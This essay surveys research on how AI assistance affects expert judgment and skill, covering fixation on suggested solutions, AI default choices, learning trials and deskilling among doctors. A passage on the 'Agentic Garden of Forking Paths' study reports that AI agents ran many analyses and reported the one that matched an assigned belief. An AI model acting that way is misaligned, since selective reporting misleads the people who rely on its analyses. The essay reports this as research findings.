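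| Level of player | Found the shorter mate with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed | Other experts' prediction for the original position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Master | 100% | Not tested | None reported |
| International Master | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Master | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% | 59% |

Everyone who missed the three-move mate was capable of finding it. Having a good solution in mind cut these experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, who would have almost no chance of beating them in a game. All of them looked for something shorter after spotting the smothered mate, but those who failed gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds. Bilalić and colleagues point out that because the first answer worked, the players got no feedback that anything was wrong with it.

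The last column shows how overconfident experts can be about finding the shorter solution. Twelve experts who had seen both solutions guessed how many players at each level would find the shorter one, and their guesses were far too high. One said that "No Master would miss" it, but nine of the 11 Masters did.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tracked chess players' eye movements for *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008). After finding the familiar solution, the players said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking at features of the position that belonged to the familiar one. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), they add that none of the Candidate Masters in this condition found the shorter mate. A reviewer who sincerely reports having considered alternatives to an AI system's suggestion may likewise have kept focusing on features that belonged to that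 suggestion.

In a later experiment, expertise protected chess players well against blunders but gave no visible protection against choosing a good move over the best one. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 experts and 17 novices four problems, each with a tempting familiar move. In three problems the move was a blunder, and every expert and most novices avoided it. In the other it was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. The groups were small and only one problem tested the suboptimal case, so the equal numbers may be partly chance. Greater expertise did help in the 2008 experiment, where all six Grand Masters escaped the effect.

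The familiar solution in these experiments came from the player's own memory, but suggestions from outside, such as an AI system's, can also keep people from finding a better answer. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 demonstration of anchoring, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. An analyst adjusting a death rate suggested by an AI system has a much better reason to stay close to that number than these people had to stay close to theirs.

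Something similar happens with AI-generated images. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), gave 60 people a visual design task that began with an example. Those who used an AI image generator stuck more closely to the example than the baseline group did, and produced fewer ideas, with less variety and originality.

The evidence comes from chess players and designers, not health economists, so the size of the effect in modelling is a guess. But modelling has the features that made the chess problem hard. Familiar structures come to mind quickly and they work, so a modeller has little reason to keep looking for a better one.

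### What AI systems choose by default

In programming, AI systems tend to suggest what is popular, which is not always what suits the task best. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, set eight AI systems a range of tasks without saying which libraries (ready-made packages of code) to use. NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The team also described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to react very fast. The AI systems still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language well suited to such work.

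A popular library is often a sensible choice because colleagues know it and it works with other tools. The AI systems also date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may choose better.

Twist and colleagues also asked the same AI systems to rank the best libraries or languages for each project, and the rankings only weakly predicted what the systems used when they wrote the code. A programmer who delegates the job may therefore get a different library or language from the one the system would have recommended, without ever seeing the ranking.

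Statistical methods raise the same problem. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians*, Dobler, Binder and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o4-mini, which has since had several successors, to combine the results of studies on how often a form of breast cancer returned after treatment. They made the request in ten separate chats and let the model choose the method. Each chat produced a different analysis, and none fully matched the approach they preferred, although they stress that no single approach is correct. The model's estimates of the overall recurrence rate ranged from 0% to 15%, compared with 8% in their own analysis.

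Some of these failures were easy to see. Two chats gave an overall rate of zero, and some gave ranges that included impossible negative rates. Other weaknesses did not show in the results. In all ten chats, the AI system chose between two standard ways of combining studies by checking whether a statistic passed a cut-off, which the literature usually advises against. The AI systems also did not mention a more reliable way of calculating uncertainty when there are few studies unless someone asked about it, which a beginner is unlikely to do.

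Newer AI systems have default choices too. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, use the same data to test six hypotheses about a stock market fund. The agents disagreed quite a lot. Trading volume can defensibly be measured in dollars or in shares, but the agents that used dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%.

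Yet all 150 agents estimated change by fitting a trend line. In an earlier study with similar hypotheses, 58% of human teams had used an approach based on relative changes, which no agent tried. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions may have favoured a trend line, which weakens the evidence that the agents overlooked the alternative. The choice of method also differed between AI systems. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one kind of statistic and every Opus agent used another. The AI system an analyst subscribes to could therefore determine the method, even if the analyst never considered which method to use.

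Running the same AI system again is a poor check, because it may return the same method every time and the user may take the agreement as confirmation. Having AI agents review one another's work did not help much either in Gao and Xiao's study. After written reviews, 42% of agents changed a measure, but the results varied almost as much as before. When the agents saw five top-rated reports, many switched to the methods in them, apparently by imitation.

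Human experts can also approve analyses that point in opposite directions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), AI agents analysed four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The researchers gave the agents opposing beliefs but told all of them to be rigorous. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one. The reports tended to agree with the assigned beliefs and often contradicted each other. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also describes AI analysts reaching different but defensible conclusions from the same data.

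An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports in Miao and colleagues' study. Three human experts with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed each of 40 of these reports, and a majority of the three passed 78% of them. The reviewers had to decide whether an analysis contained a major error, and most of the analyses probably did not, so the high pass rates are not a sign of carelessness. But the reviewers saw only a summary of the reported analysis, without the other 99 analyses, so they could not tell whether it was typical or an outlier.

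### When AI widens the choice

People also miss options when they work without AI, as the chess players did, and so do published studies. Gao and Xiao took ten papers from a leading management journal and had AI agents look for other defensible ways to analyse the same data. The choices most capable of overturning a conclusion were largely missing from the published text. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the original definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative definition.

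A user who would not have thought of anything better loses little by accepting a second-best suggestion. If the analyst in the survival example would have assumed a lifelong effect anyway, the AI system has saved her time without changing the ICER. The suggestion does harm if she would have found a better one on her own, perhaps because writing the formula for year three would have forced her to decide what happens then. The harm therefore depends on what she would have done unaided, which may be well short of the best possible model.

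AI systems can also produce far more alternatives than most people have the patience for. For the ten papers, one agent listed between 138 and 266 options per paper, and the whole exercise cost a median of $56 in computing. A separate agent judged 952 of the 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. A long list still needs a lot of ranking, and it can have gaps, because an approach that no agent proposes never gets tested.

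In *Transforming the Assessment of Uncertainty in Health Economic Models Using Generative AI*, Rawlinson, Vinand and colleagues tested a system that rebuilds a model under different structures and assumptions. They work for Estima, the company behind the construction test. Modellers normally try only a few alternatives because each one takes time to program. Starting from two published models, the system produced and assessed more than 100, and two health economists who checked the work found it highly accurate.

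This is an advance, but mostly in comparing alternatives. A health economist described those alternatives beforehand and supplied the criteria for judging whether the results were plausible. An analyst who never wondered whether the drug's effect might end could run 100 versions that all assumed a lifelong effect, even though such a system would let them try two, five and ten years in an afternoon.

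The best evidence that AI can expand what people think of comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a superhuman Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman AI arrived. They also made more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves became more closely associated with good play. The program's innovations led to further new ideas among people, so players were not simply memorising what it did.

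The study compares play before and after a particular date, so other changes in the game could explain part of the improvement. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with the view that strong AI must narrow human thinking.

Go players had two advantages that modellers often lack. They could study with the program but had to choose their own moves in a game, so they kept practising. The program also rated every move, so they could check whether an unfamiliar idea was any good. Modellers have no comparable rating for an assumption about survival in year ten, at least until patients have been followed for that long.

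A rough calculation shows when an AI system should widen a person's choice and when it should narrow it. Suppose that seeing a suggestion halves the chance that a person thinks of a better option, but the AI system also lists alternatives. A modeller who would have thought of the better option 40% of the time now does so 20% of the time. She is more likely to consider it than she was without the AI system if the list includes it more than 25% of the time, assuming that whether she thinks of it and whether the system lists it are independent. For a novice who would have thought of it 10% of the time, the list needs to include it only about 5% of the time. For an expert at 90%, the figure is about 82%. The strongest experts may need less if, like the Grand Masters, they are hard to distract.

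By this reasoning, AI systems should usually give novices more options and may well leave experts with fewer, particularly when experts delegate the task and see only one answer. But novices are the least able to rank the options. A beginner who learns from an AI system that a drug's effect might last two years, five years or a lifetime has a better list of options than before, but may still pick the wrong one.

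The effect on a profession could differ from the effect on one person. Modellers who work separately overlook different things, and a reviewer who reads many submissions has some chance of noticing what one of them missed. If most companies accepted the same AI system's default of a lifelong treatment effect, the reviewer would see that assumption in most submissions and might reasonably conclude that it was standard practice.

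## What delegation does to learning a new skill

At NICE's workshops, some attendees feared that economists who had never built a model would never learn to judge one. Researchers have studied this worry more generally by letting some people learn or practise a skill with an AI system, then testing everyone without it. On the whole, people who had the AI system do the work learned less than people who worked without it. People who asked it for explanations or hints learned about as much as those who worked without it, and in some trials more.

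### Why doing the work teaches

Suppose a junior economist builds the two-state model in a spreadsheet. Average survival with treatment should be 5 years, but her spreadsheet gives about 5.5. She checks the death rate and then the formula that moves patients from one year to the next, and both are right. Eventually she sees that she has left out the half-cycle correction, and from then on she knows what it is for and what a spreadsheet looks like without it.

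She learned this partly through the effort of using what she knew about survival to look for the fault. But she also needed the feedback that the answer should be 5, or she would have kept trusting the 5.5.

An AI system would probably have included the correction from the start. Her spreadsheet would have been right sooner, and she would have had no reason to wonder when in the year patients die. She could still have learned the point by asking why the formula subtracts half a year, if she noticed that it did.

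### Programmers learning a new library

In the best-known trial on this question, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other functions run. Everyone received written instructions and could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. All participants had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

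The quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding errors. Shen and Tamkin left out writing code, partly because anyone can look up syntax. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010), and one this large would be unlikely if the assistant had no effect.

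The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27 and calls it 17%, but 4.15 is about 15% of 27. This discrepancy matters less than the trial's small size. With 26 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true gap from about 4% to 27% of the total quiz score.

People with the assistant finished slightly faster on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The assistant did help people finish in time. Everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

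The largest gap was on the quiz questions about finding errors. During the tasks, the median participant without AI ran into three errors, while the median participant with AI ran into one. Many were typos, but some came from misunderstanding how Trio runs functions, which the quiz tested. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by running into these errors and fixing them on their own. That seems plausible, but they didn't vary the number of errors experimentally or plan the breakdown by question type in advance.

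Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, although some press reports described them as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. A senior modeller who has built only Markov models may therefore be as likely as a newcomer to learn less if she delegates her first microsimulation to AI.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant into six patterns.

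| Pattern | What people did | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, ended by delegating | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to check or fix code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
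| Code with explanations | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual questions | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly what people scored without any AI, so on this evidence half the users lost nothing by having the assistant.

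However, nobody assigned people to these patterns, and each contains between two and seven people. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious about Trio. If they would have scored 80% unaided, using the assistant lowered their scores too. Random assignment makes the overall comparison between the two halves trustworthy, but it can't rule out that skill or curiosity explains the differences between patterns.

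People who typed out the assistant's code themselves took longer than those who pasted it, but scored no better on the quiz. This suggests that thinking matters more than typing.

### When an agent writes the code

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to be worse for learning than their chat assistant, because agents require even less work from the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) supports them, though it measured something slightly different. In this trial, 54 computer science students built a five-by-five variant of noughts and crosses as a web game. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves.

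The agent's users finished faster and their games met more of the requirements. They then did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained or what would happen if a certain line changed. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, although the agent had summarised its changes and let them review each one.

Reviewing helped somewhat. Users who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically by moving on to the next request. The file-by-file reviewers also tended to know more about web programming beforehand, so reviewing may explain only part of their advantage. Even they scored below the average for students who had written the code, which weakens the case for any plan in which people stay in charge by approving what an AI system has built.

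The students then had to add features to their games with help from only the restricted chatbot. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the quality of that starting code, the students who had used the agent did worse. A modeller who inherits a good AI-built model may similarly be able to make small changes to it for a while without understanding it well.

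Using the agent also hid differences in skill from anyone who saw only the finished work. Among its users, students with weak and strong backgrounds handed in equally accurate games, but those with weak backgrounds understood theirs less.

The trial tested whether people understood one program, not whether they had become better programmers. It also does not show that programmers with agents stop trying. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents and compared them with 228 developers whose projects had none. Coding effort stayed stable, and the developers tested slightly more. Their descriptions of changes became much longer, though AI may have written them. Reviews became quicker and more permissive, but they did in the projects without agents too. The study measured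 behaviour, and a developer could keep all of this up while learning less from each change.

### Practising with the answers at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest classroom trial, which took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils practised mathematics either without AI, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version of that chatbot designed to protect learning. The protected version offered hints that teachers had prepared and avoided giving the solution. The trial ran over four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

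During practice, pupils using the ordinary chatbot got grades 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those using the guided tutor got grades 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI. If pupils without AI averaged 60 marks, for example, these pupils would have averaged about 50. The guided tutor removed most or all of this harm.

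A teacher who judged the pupils by their practice work would have thought both chatbots a great success. Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine of the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about their own learning.

The guided tutor's results are only partly encouraging. Pupils who used it solved far more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but they had no comparable advantage in the exam.

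Even a few minutes of AI help can affect how well people work alone afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three trials with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. About half were given a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers, and they could type "answer?" to get the solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

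| Trial | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the top row is probably larger than the real effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. In the improved design, they tested everyone on easy fractions before the assistant appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points, and the gap in problems skipped was small enough to be due to chance.

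These adults already knew how to do fractions, so the trials are less about learning a new skill than about what people miss when they skip the practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do, but they did not test either explanation directly. Participants were also paid the same whatever they answered, so they lost no money by skipping. A junior economist with a deadline and a manager has more reason to persist.

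As with the programmers, the harm was concentrated among people who took answers from the AI. In the improved fractions trial, 61% of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% among people who never had AI, and those who had ignored the assistant solved 89%. All of these groups had done about equally well on three fraction problems beforehand, but those problems were too few and too easy to measure skill well, and the people who ignored the assistant may well have been the best at fractions.

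### Students who let AI build their models

None of these tasks required anyone to decide what a model should contain. *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (Fredly, Odden and Zwickl, 2026) examines a task closer to a health economist's work. It draws on interviews with 19 students at the University of Oslo about an assignment from autumn 2024, in which each student or pair chose an electromagnetic phenomenon and wrote a program to simulate it. Their instructors encouraged them to use AI.

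One student began with equations he had already learned to code, then asked ChatGPT to make the problem more complicated until he had a program he could not explain. He told the interviewer that he should have settled on the equation before writing any code, a step a health economist would call conceptualisation.

Another student was simulating the fields inside a fusion reactor and kept asking ChatGPT why his code didn't work. His model left out one of the fields, as he could have learned from a basic article on the subject. Fredly and colleagues found that the AI systems were particularly unhelpful with this kind of fault. They were good at repairing code, but when the physics was wrong, they often suggested fixes and additions to a model that needed a different structure.

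Twelve of the 19 students took substantial shortcuts in debugging, often by pasting their code into an AI tool and asking for a corrected version. They valued the hours this saved, though several recognised they were missing the chance to learn how to find errors. The students who got the most out of AI for coding gave it small tasks they understood well, such as adding one complication to a simulation that already ran.

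Some students learned from the AI system's mistakes. One asked for code to simulate the magnetic field of a ring and got code for an electric field instead, but the code was close enough to show him how to proceed. As AI systems improve, students will get fewer wrong answers that they have to think about, which may be a drawback.

The interviews show how the students worked, but nobody tested how much they learned. Students also knew that the interviews would be about AI, so those who had relied on it most may have chosen not to take part.

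Good intentions probably aren't enough to prevent delegation. Every student Fredly and colleagues interviewed said understanding the work was important, and around half said time pressure had influenced how they used AI. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (Rahe and Maalej, 2025) reports an experiment in which 37 beginners could use a chatbot on an exercise it couldn't solve directly. Of these, 23 chose to use it, and most of those eventually asked it for a full solution. Many then fell into a cycle of submitting its faulty code and asking for a fix.

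### When people learned more with AI

The strongest evidence that AI does not always prevent learning comes from a workplace. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer introduced an AI system that suggested what to say to customers. They resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality.

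During occasional outages, the workers had to manage without the system. These outages make a good natural experiment because nobody chose when they would happen. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from NBER, the US research organisation that also published the study, reports that workers who had been using the system still outperformed those who never had, so they seem to have learned the answers.

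The gains during outages were largest among workers who had used the system longer and followed its suggestions more closely. In the trial with programmers, by contrast, those who relied heavily on AI tended to score low. The workers chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so perhaps the most conscientious ones both followed and remembered them. But the outage results would be hard to explain if following AI always stopped people from learning.

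Students can gain as well. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. A random half could use any AI tool, and about 70% of that half did. Everyone then took a test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, both without AI. They had not known that there would be more tests.

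| Measure, all without AI | Gain from having had access to AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) | 0.021 |
| Test a week later | 3.9 percentage points (0.21 SD) | 0.068 |
| Essay quality a week later | 0.24 SD | 0.083 |

The later gains just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so they could be due to chance, though both are in the same direction. The first-day result is also less reliable because some students broke the rules during the test, and more of them were in the AI group. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain on that test from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations (SD). Nobody broke the rules a week later.

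Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs. Of the students who used AI, 61% used it only as an aid, mainly by asking for explanations, 9% only had it do the work for them, and most of the rest did both. The students who only had it do the work scored 1.5 standard deviations above students without AI on the essays they wrote with it, but their advantage had vanished a week later. This group was only about seven people, and they had chosen to work that way.

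Other studies support these results. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of the studies tested AI systems adapted for teaching, so the average is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, for example, people practising mathematics gained 17% with help written by ChatGPT, compared with about 2% for people with no help. The help included worked solutions, but the learners could not give ChatGPT their test problems.

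### What separates the cases

Differences in how many people delegated account for much of the disagreement between the trials. Liu and colleagues' participants, most of whom took answers from the AI, did worse on average. The Middlebury students, few of whom relied on AI to do the work, did better on average.

Comparing people by how they chose to use AI is weak evidence, but Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that assigned the way of using it at random. Everyone had the same AI tool, and a random group received a version or instructions that discouraged simply taking answers. In four of the experiments, including the Turkish trial, this group did better on later tests, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two there was no clear difference. One of those two tested written guidance, which reduced how often students pasted in their questions but did not raise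 their exam scores. So delegation probably causes some of the harm. However, these experiments compare the group with other people who had AI, who are easier to outperform than people who practised without it.

Differences in how people used AI don't fully explain why the results differ. If only 9% of the people in the improved fractions trial had taken answers and the rest had asked for hints, with each group scoring as it actually did, the average would have been about 75%, still slightly below the 77% for people without AI. The harm would have nearly disappeared, but people with AI would not have gained as they did at Middlebury.

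The rest may be due to what people were trying to learn. The Middlebury students needed facts and explanations, which a chatbot can supply, while the adults in the fractions trial needed practice at a procedure and got less of it each time they took an answer from the assistant.

Customer support is unusual because the workers could learn a great deal from finished answers. The same questions keep coming up, whereas the programmers saw each solution only once. A worker who sends the suggested reply soon sees whether it solved the customer's problem, and after many similar cases she hardly needs the suggestion. The system had also learned from the most successful workers' conversations, so she was in effect studying their best replies.

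*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a different explanation for why AI sometimes helps weaker users and sometimes harms them. In its account, AI helped when it had expertise that users lacked or was reliable at the task, and did harm when users had to decide for themselves what to accept. This explanation has some merit, but customer-support workers also decided whether to follow each suggestion, and a completely reliable assistant did not improve people's fraction skills. Learning seems to depend more on what the person still has to do than on the AI's reliability, though reliability matters for the quality of the work.

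A junior modeller's work includes both kinds of learning. She will come across the half-cycle correction in nearly every model, and could probably learn it from good AI-built examples, much as the support workers learned their replies. Deciding whether a drug's effect lasts for life is harder to learn this way, because the right answer differs from drug to drug and she may wait ten years to find out whether she chose well.

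Learning also depends on how people use the time AI saves. Every student in the Middlebury study had 35 minutes, so those who spent less time writing spent more time reading. Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that AI will raise learning in general, because students at home can finish early and do something else. Similarly, an employee who finishes a model early usually gets another one to build.

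### Short tests and older systems

Shen and Tamkin tested people within minutes of the task, and so did Liu and colleagues. A programmer who delegates her first task with the Trio library might catch up when she needs the library again. If so, an immediate quiz would exaggerate the harm.

The best long-run evidence suggests that students don't simply catch up. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), by Sina Rismanchian and colleagues, analysed millions of interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, over almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are much harder to hand over. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that time per word problem fell by 31% among high school students and 27% among college students, while time per graphing problem hardly changed.

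Before ChatGPT was released, college students who had practised on the platform answered about 80% of word problems correctly on a supervised placement test. After its release, the figure fell to about 60%, while scores on graphing problems did not decline. Weaker schooling or the effects of the pandemic should have lowered both. The researchers could not see whether anyone was using AI, but time spent on word problems returned to normal in supervised exams, and it is difficult to think of an explanation other than AI use for the whole pattern. The study also covers ordinary use of AI, in which no researcher set the time limit or chose the tool.

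There is less long-run evidence about programming. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* on a University of New South Wales study in which students with AI scored higher but retained less. No published trial appears to have followed junior programmers or modellers for a year or more while some worked with agents and others did not. Studies of people who already had a skill, such as experienced doctors, cover longer periods, but they concern skill decay rather than learning.

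Another objection is that the AI systems in these trials are old. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, and Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, all now several generations behind. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many earlier studies, found no significant difference between versions of the AI system. This is somewhat reassuring, but the versions it compared include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much closer to each other than either is to a current agent.

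Better systems could improve or worsen the results. They explain things more clearly and make fewer mistakes that a beginner would accept without checking, but they also make delegation more tempting because their answers are nearly always good enough to hand in. Shen and Tamkin's guess that agents will do more harm than chat assistants seems more likely than not to be right, and the web game trial is consistent with it. But nobody has compared agents and chat assistants over a long period.

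The most fundamental objection is that people may not need these skills any more. One of the students who built the web game asked "What's the point of learning all this" when AI could do it. Few people regret that programmers no longer learn to write machine code, and a health economist who never memorises Excel functions has probably lost little.

The objection is stronger for some skills than for others. Shen and Tamkin deliberately left code writing out of their quiz, and the gap appeared in the skills that people use to check an AI system's work. Liu and colleagues make the related point that a calculator can do fractions, but pupils who never master them will struggle with algebra. In modelling, building the spreadsheet by hand may matter mainly because it makes a beginner think about survival, and a firm could perhaps find a quicker way to get her to think about it.

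None of these trials tested whether people can recognise a suboptimal suggestion. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, asks the similar question of whether people can still spot a mistake in a convincing answer, but a suboptimal suggestion contains no mistake. In a direct test, some junior economists would build their models by hand for a year or two while others delegated the building. The researchers would then give all of them a model that assumes the drug works for life, and count how many ask what happens when patients stop taking it.

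## Skill loss among professionals who already had the skill

The trials on learning provide little evidence about a senior health economist who built her first survival model by hand fifteen years ago. She already has the skill, so the risk for her is skill decay.

Most of the evidence on skill decay comes from doctors, airline pilots and accountants, none of whom were using generative AI. The doctors used image-recognition software, while the pilots and accountants used older automation that follows fixed rules. But all three groups had handed over part of a skilled job, and researchers could see how they managed without help.

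### Which skills fade first, and who notices

Skills that take deliberate thought seem to fade faster than practised movements. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of which steps remained and picturing where the aircraft was. Good initial training protected the physical skills, but the mental ones needed regular practice however well the pilots had learned them.

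Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, draw the same conclusion from later research on skill decay. They add that people can get out of practice without leaving the job. A modeller who has an AI system choose the structure, then checks the inputs and writes the report herself, still works on models all day but no longer practises choosing structures.

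Macnamara and colleagues expect AI assistants to cause more skill decay than autopilots do, because the assistants take over more of the thinking. Their paper is theoretical and has no new data. The decay could be smaller than they expect, because AI assistants also show users worked answers. The customer-support workers in the earlier outage study seem to have learned from such answers.

They also suggest that experts may not notice their own decline. People who give up a task altogether know that they are out of practice, but a surgeon who uses an AI assistant keeps operating successfully, so she has no obvious reason to wonder how well she would choose a technique alone. The same applies to a modeller whose AI-built models get through review. This is plausible, but testing it would mean asking experts to rate their unaided skill and then measuring it.

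### Polish doctors after the software arrived

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor is looking partly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

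In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) could therefore compare unaided examinations by doctors who had become used to the software with examinations from the three months before it was introduced.

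The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for almost 28 years on average. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and fell at all four centres.

Differences in the patients' age and sex do not explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. The share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points for age alone to lower the rate by six points, and a three-year change in the median suggests a much smaller drop. The later group also included more men, which would be expected to raise the rate because men have more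 adenomas. The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both age and sex.

The change in workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said the doctors may have been more rushed or more tired. The waiting-list patients may also have differed from earlier patients in ways that nobody recorded. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients in the main comparison had come for an examination.

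Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. This is puzzling because an analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had become worse at working without the software. That would fit their figures, but so would the simpler explanation that something about those months, such as the patients or the pace of work, lowered detection with and without the software.

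Chance may have enlarged the drop as well. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those centres had just had an unusually good autumn. The five women's combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's combined rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

### Lost skill or a change of habit

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when such software is running. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software's marks may keep waiting on a day when none appear. She could probably break that habit much faster than relearn a skill.

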